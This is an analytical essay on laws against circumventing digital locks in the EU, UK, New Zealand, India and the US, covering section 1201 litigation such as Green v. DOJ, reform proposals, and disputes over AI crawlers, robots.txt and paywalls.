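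The list in Article 6(4) omits criticism and review, so it does not help a critic who wants to use thirty seconds of a film, although the same directive lets countries permit quotation for those purposes. The rule also excludes works that people obtain on demand under agreed terms, which would cover most streaming services. *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (vLex, 2019) later removed the on-demand limit for its own exceptions, which include text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

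### Nintendo and the test of proportion

Nintendo put an encrypted code on the cartridges and discs for its DS and Wii consoles, and the consoles checked for it. Pirated games lacked the code and would not start, but neither would homemade programs. The Italian company PC Box sold consoles together with homemade programs and equipment that switched off the check. It argued that Nintendo's real aim was to keep out independent software for playing films and music. A Milan court asked the EU's highest court how far Article 6 protected Nintendo's system.

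In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a lock can be split between a game and a console, but limited the protection such a lock receives.

1. The law protects a lock only against acts that need the copyright owner's permission, which are copying a work, distributing copies and communicating it to the public.
2. The lock must be suitable for preventing those acts and must go no further than necessary.
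3. National judges should ask whether a different lock would have interfered less with lawful activities while protecting the owner equally well. They can compare the cost, practicality and effectiveness of the alternatives.
4. The console maker's intended use for its product does not settle the matter. Judges should look at the purpose of the device that defeats the lock. They can consider how often people use it for pirated games and how often for lawful purposes, as IPPT's *Circumventing technological measures can be legitimate under certain circumstances* (2014) explains.

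The judges left the Milan court to apply this test. The test resembles the Federal Circuit's approach in *Chamberlain*, because both tie the protection of locks to the rights of copyright owners. But under the European test, courts also examine the lock itself, and a company can lose because it could have built a narrower one. Blizzard might well have lost its World of Warcraft case under that test, since the Ninth Circuit found that Blizzard's scan for bots did not protect any of the company's rights as a copyright owner.

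The drawback is that a small firm wanting to sell compatible software cannot easily predict whether a judge will find that Nintendo should have used another lock, and proving it could require expensive technical evidence.

The EU covers locks on computer programs in a separate software directive. The Court of Justice quoted a passage from the 2001 directive that leaves those locks to the separate law and says that protection for locks should not hinder cryptography research. The software directive targets people who circulate tools, or possess them for commercial purposes, when the tools' sole intended purpose is unauthorised circumvention. It does not require countries to ban circumvention itself. The researcher who decrypts her own router's firmware is therefore in a better legal position in the EU than in the Ninth Circuit, though she still has to show that copyright law lets her copy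 and analyse the program. Nintendo's games count as more than programs because they contain pictures and sound.

### The United Kingdom

Britain adopted these rules in 2003 and kept them after leaving the EU. Section 296ZA of its copyright statute bans knowingly circumventing the protection on works "other than a computer program". It exempts cryptography research unless the circumvention or the publication of the findings harms the copyright owner's rights.

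Section 296 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* deals with programs. It applies only to people who supply tools or publish information when they know or have reason to believe that others will use them to make infringing copies. Someone who decrypts a smart lock's firmware to look for flaws does not break either section. She could also publish the decryption program if she had no reason to expect piracy, which the US exemption does not allow.

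### Countries that tie the ban to infringement

New Zealand's current rules apply to suppliers. The *Copyright Act 1994* makes it an offence to sell a circumvention device in the course of business while knowing that people will, or are likely to, use it to infringe copyright. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of NZ$150,000, or both. Publishing information on how to get past a lock is unlawful only if the publisher intends others to use it to infringe.

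Section 226E adds that nothing in the Act prevents anyone from using a device to do something copyright law permits. A user who cannot do this herself can ask the company that issued the work for help. If the company refuses or takes too long to reply, she can ask a librarian, an archivist or a school to do it for her, at no more than cost. Encryption researchers may also circumvent if they have relevant training or experience and take reasonable steps to get permission.

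When New Zealand's rules were new, the International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA) objected that they would never prohibit the act of breaking a digital lock, whatever the person's motive, even though breaking it leaves the work unprotected for others to copy. This is the best argument against New Zealand's approach. But someone who breaks the lock on a film and shares the film still infringes copyright, so the studio loses a claim against her only if she does nothing unlawful with the film.

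New Zealand is giving up this model under trade agreements with the EU and Britain. *Policy decisions on copyright including free trade agreement obligations* (2026), a Cabinet paper from the business ministry (MBIE), explains that the current Act does not protect access controls. The government plans to repeal the existing rules and ban the act of circumvention for both kinds of lock by 1 May 2028. It will adapt rules that Parliament passed in 2016 but that have not taken effect. They were written for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States negotiated and then abandoned.

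The ministry's *Updates to the Copyright Act* promises exceptions in "limited circumstances". The wording of these exceptions will determine how much freedom researchers keep. The government will settle the rules on locks separately from those on AI training, since Cabinet has asked for a report on copyright and generative AI by 31 March 2027, according to the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *New Zealand Copyright Act changes to watch* (2026).

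India bans the act of circumvention but requires a link to infringement. Section 65A of its Copyright Act, which Parliament added in 2012, punishes a person who circumvents a lock "with the intention of infringing" the rights it protects. The penalty is up to two years in prison and a fine. The section allows circumvention for any purpose the Act does not expressly prohibit, and it separately protects encryption research, as well as security testing that the system's owner has authorised.

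The Indian section has no separate ban on tools. Anyone who helps another person circumvent for a permitted purpose must keep a record of that person's name, address and purpose. A shop that decrypted discs for film critics could operate legally in India if it kept these records, but it would violate the tool ban in the United States. The records would be hard to keep for someone who publishes a free program online and never learns who downloads it.

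### The EU's code for AI crawlers

The EU has also asked AI companies for promises about locks. Its AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains two commitments about crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

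Signatories promise not to circumvent "effective technological measures", as the 2001 directive defines them, and in particular to respect paywalls and subscription barriers. They also promise to use crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt. Both commitments cover crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf, so a company cannot avoid them by hiring a scraping firm.

The commitment on robots.txt goes beyond what US law requires, since a New York judge has held that ignoring the file is not circumvention. The Code is consistent with that ruling because it deals with robots.txt separately from locks. The file matters in Europe because the 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right in an appropriate way, which a robots.txt file can do. A company that ignores a valid reservation loses the exception and may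 be infringing copyright. An American court would instead ask whether the copying was fair use.

The wording on paywalls is also broad. A signatory that stripped out paywall code, as NewsBreak's bots did, would have trouble arguing that it had respected the paywall, although NewsBreak won its case in the United States. But the commitments concern collecting data for mining and for training models, so they probably do not cover an agent that opens a page to buy ink for a shopper.

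The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. NVIDIA, Apple, ByteDance and Snap, all defendants in the American YouTube suits, are not listed.

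Companies that don't sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are still bound by the AI Act and must show compliance another way. The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

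Those powers are four months old, and they apply to breaches of the Act, not of the Code. A company that breaks its promise on robots.txt loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office would still have to show that the company's copyright policy fell short. The Code does not give publishers a right to sue. Each signatory must provide a contact for complaints and deal with them fairly and within a reasonable time. If that fails, a publisher has to bring an ordinary copyright claim in a national court.

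## The case for keeping, narrowing or repealing the ban

New Zealand is preparing to ban the act of circumvention, while campaigners want Canada to drop its ban. In the United States, the core of section 1201 has stood since 1998 despite continuing debate. Supporters and critics tend to defend or attack the section as a whole, but an argument for banning circumvention tools often gives little support for banning the act itself.

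### Locks and the supply of works

Copyright owners' main argument is about what they would do without the law.

1. An owner can choose not to release a work online, or to release it late.
2. One unlocked copy can supply everyone who would otherwise have paid.
3. Experts can break any lock, so a lock protects a work only if the law stops people from breaking it and from passing round the means.
4. Without the ban, the public would therefore get fewer works online.

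The government relied on this argument when it defended section 1201 in court. In the appeal ruling *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, Tatel (2022) cited a sworn declaration that owners "would not disseminate their valuable copyrighted" content without protection against serial copying. He also cited the Copyright Office's 2017 study of section 1201, which concluded that digital markets work only if owners have a legal right to stop people from evading paywalls.

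The history of music sales counts against the first premise. Apple's iTunes store stopped locking its music downloads in 2009, with the record companies' agreement, and the companies went on selling them. But the argument is much stronger for subscriptions and rentals. A streaming service sells a month's access to its films, and a person who gets in without paying may never make an infringing copy, so the ban protects a business that infringement law may not.

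The argument does nothing for locks on ordinary products. No manufacturer would refuse to sell tractors because farmers could read the software inside them.

### Catching piracy at its source

Once someone breaks the digital lock on a film, thousands of people can share copies. The studio may find some of them, but they are numerous and seldom worth suing, and it can't tell from the copies who broke the lock. Copyright owners therefore want the law to apply before the copying starts.

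This argument supports the tool ban fairly well, because a company that sells circumvention tools has to advertise, and the owner can find it. It is a poor argument for the act ban, because a person who decrypts a disc at home is as hard to detect as one who copies a disc at home. In the 12 lawsuits that Weinberg thought close to the act ban's purpose, the owner had also alleged infringement, so the ban had not helped the owner act earlier.

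Copyright owners can answer that a ban deters people who would never be caught, as most laws do, though this effect is very difficult to measure. Free programs for decrypting discs and downloading videos have circulated for two decades, so the deterrent effect is probably greatest on casual users and companies with assets to lose.

### Whether exemptions are enough

Defenders also argue that when the ban hinders a lawful use, the people affected can already request an exemption through the triennial rulemaking. Congress provided the rulemaking as a "fail-safe", and the Librarian has granted more exemptions in recent rounds than in early ones.

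Critics reply that applying for an exemption costs a great deal, and that the outcome can depend on who is in office. Weinberg notes that in 2010 the Register recommended refusing an exemption that let blind people use text-to-speech software on locked electronic books. The Librarian overruled her, but blind readers would have lost the exemption if the Librarian had agreed with her.

The more serious problem is that exemptions leave the ban on circumvention tools in place, so a blind reader who cannot write software may gain little from an exemption.

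### AI scraping as a reason for stronger locks

In the past two years owners have added the argument that AI companies copy on a scale no human reader could match, can put the results into products that compete with the originals, and leave websites to pay for serving their bots. Some of the law's critics accept part of this. In June 2026 Tori Noble, whose articles are collected in *Tori Noble's Techdirt Profile*, defended automated access but granted that AI bots can slow websites down or knock them offline, and that some sites cannot afford to upgrade.

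Server load is a real problem, but it has little to do with copyright. A bot that requests the same page of train times a million times causes it too. Contract and tort law address it better where courts let website owners use them.

The argument about competing products is closer to copyright's purpose, but owners can already sue for infringement. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026), a digest from a group that represents copyright owners, reported well over 100 AI copyright suits. That month, 35 publishers of nearly 400 local and regional newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The group lists claims for infringement and for removing bylines and copyright notices, but none for circumvention.

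The ban would matter to such plaintiffs mainly if courts decide that training an AI model is fair use. Section 1201 would then let a publisher stop, or charge for, something that copyright law permits. Owners think this is right, because a publisher that cannot refuse access cannot sell a licence. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) takes the opposite view on behalf of authors who want their work to reach readers, warning that if a robots.txt file or a site's terms could settle what visitors may do, fair use would be "at the mercy of private website owners". The disagreement is largely about whether fair use is a right the public should be able to exercise or only a defence to infringement claims, which would leave owners free to try to block the use in the first place.

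### What the critics say

Opponents start from the uses that copyright law leaves free.

1. People may quote, criticise, study and repair without the owner's permission.
2. A lock cannot tell a lawful use from an unlawful one.
3. The ban forbids breaking the lock in either case.
4. So whoever designs the lock decides what people may do, and Congress has handed over a choice that copyright law used to make.

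The usual reply is that fair use has never entitled anyone to the work itself. A reviewer's right to quote from a film does not include entering the cinema without a ticket. That is a good answer when the person has paid for nothing, but, like the comparison with a locked room, it fits badly when she has bought the disc or the router. The law treats both people alike, and much of the disagreement about it would disappear if it distinguished between them.

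Critics also say that the ban discourages research. The surveys show that legal risk does deter some researchers, but they don't measure how much of this is due to section 1201. Security organisations have mostly responded by seeking broader exemptions. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council did so for AI testing, and Rapid7 did so for security research.

The writer Cory Doctorow, a long-standing adviser to EFF, puts more weight on competition. He argues that the ban lets the manufacturer of almost any product make it legally risky for others to supply rival parts, apps or repairs. EFF's Walsh (2020) testified that large US carmakers had used anti-circumvention law against Autel and Dorman, which make diagnostic tools that compete with the official ones. Authors Alliance and EFF (2025) took the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and described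 the Librarian's three-yearly rules as an "overlooked but highly influential set of anti-competitive regulations".

Defenders of the ban can point out that Lexmark and Chamberlain both lost in court, and that exemptions now cover many kinds of repair. But the litigation took years, and the exemptions don't cover selling the diagnostic tools that garages need. Manufacturers have a better argument in some industries, where a lock may also stop an owner from disabling a safety feature or emissions control. That would justify a rule about safety or emissions, but copyright law is an odd place for it.

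Finally, critics say that the act ban adds little to infringement law. Of Weinberg's 12 suits, two ended in the plaintiff's favour, eight ended in confidential settlements, and two were still running. He found no publicly resolved case in which an owner won on circumvention but lost on infringement. Some of the locks were minimal, and in two photography cases the lock was only a setting that disabled right-clicking on an image. Plaintiffs in other suits among the 34 had added act-ban claims to an inheritance dispute and to a case about impersonation on Facebook and Tinder.

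Weinberg's figures don't cover the tool ban, which is probably more useful to film studios than the act ban, and some defendants may have settled because a second claim added pressure. The act ban can also help plaintiffs who can't sue for infringement. The satellite broadcaster DISH sued a man who allegedly retransmitted its programmes, but it had no infringement claim, presumably because it only licensed them from others. It did have claims under communications law, though.

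The YouTube suits are a better counterexample, because many of the creators could not easily sue for infringement. Critics would answer that the ban lets these creators escape the ordinary limits of copyright.

### Green v. Department of Justice

In July 2016 EFF sued the Justice Department to have section 1201's access-control bans struck down as a violation of free speech. It represented Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist who looks for security flaws, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor. Green wanted to publish an academic book on security research with examples of code that gets past access controls. Huang wanted to sell NeTVCR, a device for saving and editing high-definition video that would let a viewer put a presidential debate and a commentator's live blog on one screen. To do so, it would defeat HDCP, the encryption that protects video on its way to a television.

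They argued that the law was unconstitutional when used against their own projects (the "as-applied" claims) and invalid for everyone (the "facial" claims). In 2019 the trial judge dismissed the facial claims but let the as-applied claims proceed, because the government had not shown that the ban burdened no more speech than necessary. Two years later the judge refused to issue an order protecting the two men while the case continued, and they appealed.

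Judge Tatel's December 2022 ruling rejected Green's request without deciding whether the law could apply to him. At the hearing, the court asked the government's lawyer whether Green could lawfully publish his book even if it contained enough code for a reader to assemble a working tool, and the lawyer said yes. Green therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution and lacked standing to seek the order.

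Huang's request did raise the constitutional question. The government accepted that code written for people to read is speech. Tatel then had to decide whether section 1201 targets what the code expresses, because courts judge such laws much more strictly. He relied on a recent Supreme Court ruling about billboards in Austin, Texas, where the rules for a sign depended on whether it advertised something on the same site. The Supreme Court held that the city was not regulating a sign's message merely because an official had to read the sign to apply the rule. By the same reasoning, section 1201 targets only what a program does, even though a court has to read the program to see whether it breaks a lock.

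The milder test, intermediate scrutiny, asks whether a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. Tatel thought the law passed easily, because preventing mass piracy was an important interest and NeTVCR would have exposed almost anything a modern television can display to piracy. Huang had argued mainly for the stricter test and, in Tatel's view, had no meaningful answer under the milder one. The ruling is therefore less decisive than it sounds. It was also only an early prediction of the outcome, and it concerned a device that opened nearly every video service. A critic who decrypts one disc would have a much stronger case.

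The two men then dropped their as-applied claims and appealed on the facial ones. EFF (2023) argued on their behalf that section 1201(a) burdens a vast amount of lawful speech and that copyright owners rarely use it for its supposed purpose. It also compared the triennial rulemaking to film censorship. The Supreme Court allows officials to license speech in advance only if they decide promptly and a court can quickly review a refusal, and the rulemaking, which takes more than a year, meets neither condition. News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, joined a brief on the other side arguing that section 1201 is consistent with free speech and supports it.

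In *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, decided in August 2024, Pillard (2024) wrote for a three-judge panel and rejected both arguments. To void a law for everyone, a challenger has to show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The plaintiffs had not shown this, because the ban on breaking locks covers plenty of conduct that expresses nothing. The panel also held that the rulemaking was not censorship, because the Librarian decides about kinds of use and does not judge what an applicant wants to say. *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*, a lawyers' note on Mondaq, overstates the decision by summarising it as holding that section 1201 regulates conduct and so raises no free-speech issue. The same court had tested the law against the First Amendment two years earlier.

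Pillard acknowledged that fair use has "some constitutional pedigree" but added that Congress may alter its limits. A film-maker or researcher without an exemption can still argue that the ban is unconstitutional in her case if it stops her from making a particular fair use. The government's concession about Green's book may reassure authors who fear prosecution, but it does not bind a company that sues under section 1203, and the company might call the printed code a tool.

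The trial judge held in 2019 that the rulemaking was exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unreasonable decisions by government agencies. The appeals court rejected that view in June 2024, in a separate case brought by the medical-imaging industry. If the Librarian refuses an exemption, petitioners can now ask a judge whether the refusal was reasonable.

### What the Copyright Office would change

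The most detailed official review began in December 2015 after John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked for it. The U.S. Copyright Office took public comments, held meetings in Washington and San Francisco, and reported to Congress in June 2017. According to the Office's own summary, its *Section 1201 Study* (2017) concluded that the law's structure and scope "remain sound".

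Owners quote that conclusion, but the Office also recommended several changes to the statute:

- wider permanent exceptions for security research and encryption research
- new permanent exceptions for repair and for assistive reading technology
- a power for the Librarian to let third parties help the people an exemption covers.

The last of these would matter most in practice, because it would let a farmer with an exemption hire a mechanic to use it. The Office did not propose a general requirement that violations be linked to infringement. It sped up renewals on its own authority, but Congress has not enacted its other proposals.

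### Bills in Congress

Congress has acted once, on mobile phones. An exemption had allowed owners to "unlock" their phones so they could switch networks, but the Librarian let it lapse for new phones in early 2013. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in August 2014 the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act restored the exemption and allowed owners to have someone else unlock the phone for them. Allowing that help is the same idea as the Office's proposal about third parties, but limited to one kind of device.

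Broader bills have failed. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced the Unlocking Technology Act in 2013 with support from both parties. It would have made circumvention unlawful only if its purpose was to infringe copyright or help others infringe, and applied the same principle to tools. She tried again in 2015, and that bill also expired without a vote. In 2022 Mondaire Jones, a New York Democrat, and Victoria Spartz, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Freedom to Repair Act, which would have permanently allowed people to break locks for repair and to make and sell tools for doing so. The bill expired in January 2023.

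Congress currently leans towards enforcement. According to the Copyright Alliance, the leaders of both parties backed "site blocking", which would let courts order internet providers to cut off foreign piracy websites, at a House subcommittee hearing on 30 June 2026. The witnesses included the president of the actors' union and the head of a software trade association.

### Five reforms and two defendants

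The proposals differ a good deal in whom they would help. Two possible beneficiaries are a researcher who decrypts a smart lock's firmware and a company whose software poses as human visitors to get past a public forum's bot check, then collects the posts for sale.

| Reform | The researcher | The scraping company |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention is unlawful only if connected to infringement | She needs no exemption, and can publish her decryption program if the rule covers tools. | It can rely on fair use. If its copying infringes, it is liable for circumvention too. |
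| Permanent research exemption | She no longer depends on a renewal every three years. | No change |
| Exemptions that also cover tools | She can share her decryption program for research. | No change, unless the Librarian exempts scraping |
| Bot barriers on public pages are not access controls | No change | It has no liability under section 1201, but can still face claims for infringement or breach of contract. |
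| Full repeal | She can decrypt and publish. Contract terms, copyright and the CFAA still apply. | As in the row above, and paywalls lose the protection of section 1201 as well |

Requiring a link to infringement would help scrapers less than their opponents fear. Judge Engelmayer found that Reddit's complaint would have met such a requirement. The main change would be that the scraping company could later argue fair use. Subscription services have more to lose, because the ban would no longer cover viewers who bypass a login only to watch. Congress could address that by making it unlawful to bypass a lock to avoid paying. That rule would not affect the security researcher, who has already paid for her device.

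The Copyright Office has supported something close to a permanent exemption for research. Such an exemption would be better if the Librarian of Congress could still widen it. Researchers are still struggling with the conditions of the permanent exceptions that Congress wrote in 1998, while the Librarian has improved the temporary exemption twice.

Copyright owners' best objection concerns tools. A program that unlocks e-books for a blind reader works equally well for a pirate. A narrower rule could let researchers share tools with colleagues and reviewers, as section 1201(g) already does for encryption research, and let repair shops use them on customers' devices.

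The proposal about bot barriers follows from McCarthy's objection to Google's suit. He compares SearchGuard to a traffic cop that manages how visitors reach a page, and argues that this controls their conduct, not their access to a work. The rule would have to define a public page, which would be difficult for newspaper sites that allow five free articles a month. If only pages behind a login had legal protection, websites would also have a reason to require a login for everything, so a rule meant to keep the web open could make it harder for people to read. Reddit has already restricted what people can read without logging in, as Stoltz complained.

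Piracy would still be illegal after full repeal. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product and promotes its use for infringement is liable for its customers' infringement. But a seller who advertised disc-copying software for backups would probably be safe, and studios would regard that as a serious loss. Researchers would gain almost nothing from repeal that they wouldn't gain from limiting the ban, including its rules on tools, to conduct linked to infringement. The case for full repeal therefore rests mostly on the benefits to scrapers and tool sellers and on the cost of litigation.

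### The campaign for repeal abroad

The United States spent two decades persuading other countries to copy section 1201. An article about Green's suit, preserved by News Sniffer, pointed out that if the law were struck down, those countries would have to decide whether to keep enforcing a rule the United States had abandoned. Green lost, but US tariffs have given them another reason to ask whether to keep enforcing it.

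Since January 2025 Doctorow has urged Canada to answer the tariffs by repealing its ban. His argument has four steps.

1. Canada adopted the ban in 2012 under US pressure, in return for good access to the American market.
2. The United States has now imposed tariffs anyway, so Canada is no longer getting what it paid for.
3. Retaliatory tariffs would make goods dearer for Canadians.
4. Repeal would make things cheaper. Canadian firms could sell repair tools, rival app stores and software for locked devices, at the expense of American manufacturers.

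He has taken the case to Europe as well, including to a hackers' conference in Hamburg in December 2025.

Repealing the ban would break a promise Canada made in its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. The United States could bring a complaint and, if it won, withdraw trade benefits. Supporters of repeal reply that the United States is badly placed to complain because it has put tariffs on Canadian goods. But under the agreement a US breach does not excuse a Canadian one, and Canadian exporters still rely on the parts that work. Canada could also leave the agreement on six months' notice, but it would lose far more than it would gain from being allowed to sell jailbreaking software.

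According to the Copyright Alliance, in June 2026 the US Trade Representative listed Brazil's failure to join the 1996 WIPO treaties among its reasons for proposing action that included tariffs. A government might conclude that weak legal protection for digital locks invites tariffs. But Canada belongs to the treaties and got tariffs anyway, which is the second step in Doctorow's argument.

It is also hard to know how big a business Canadian firms could build by selling circumvention tools. Section 1201 bans importing them, so the firms could not lawfully sell to the United States, the largest market nearby. They could sell only at home and in countries with weaker bans. Canada's recent record doesn't suggest that it is eager to try this. In June 2025 it dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, to restart trade talks.

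An EU country cannot repeal its ban alone because the 2001 directive requires one, so the EU would have to amend the directive. Britain no longer has to follow the directive, but its trade agreement with the EU requires it to protect technological measures. No country appears to have repealed its ban in response to the tariffs.

A middle course gets less attention. A country bound only by the WIPO treaty could follow India and punish only people who intend to infringe. Canada is also bound by a trade agreement, but it could make fuller use of that agreement's exception for reverse engineering.

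### Whether AI money has changed the reform coalition

For most of the law's history, its critics were researchers, librarians, film-makers, repairers, digital-rights groups and some makers of compatible products. Companies with an interest in AI have now joined them in court. In March 2026 SerpApi argued that Reddit's claims should fail because they lacked a link to infringement, the same rule under which a maker of garage remotes won its case in 2004. Suno and Udio supported Yout's appeal.

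Readers may therefore suspect that reform has become a cause for scrapers. Hamilton (2026) disclosed in *EFF Thanks SerpApi For Helping Us Protect Free Speech Online*, a post on EFF's website, that SerpApi has donated to EFF every year since 2018, but not how much. The post appeared while Stoltz and others at EFF were criticising the suits against SerpApi. The donations are a reason to read EFF's commentary on those suits with caution, but they do not explain its position on section 1201. EFF was defending Felten in 2001 and filed Green's suit in 2016, before SerpApi gave it anything, and it also has about 32,000 individual donors.

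AI companies also have conflicting interests in the ban. Google wants to train models on other people's work, but it is also the plaintiff that has argued hardest that a bot check counts as an access control. Any AI company that sells access through a login has some reason to want the law to protect that login.

The larger shift may be among creators. People who make reaction videos need fair use, and film-makers have spent years asking for exemptions to use clips. Documentary groups filed briefs for Green. Now YouTube creators are suing AI companies under section 1201, and they would lose the advantages that led them to use it if liability depended on infringement. Writers and artists don't all agree, and Authors Alliance still opposes using the law against scraping. But a proposal like Lofgren's would now face opposition from independent creators as well as studios, and its supporters would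 have to explain why a rule that frees the researcher with the smart lock should also help a company that downloaded a million videos.
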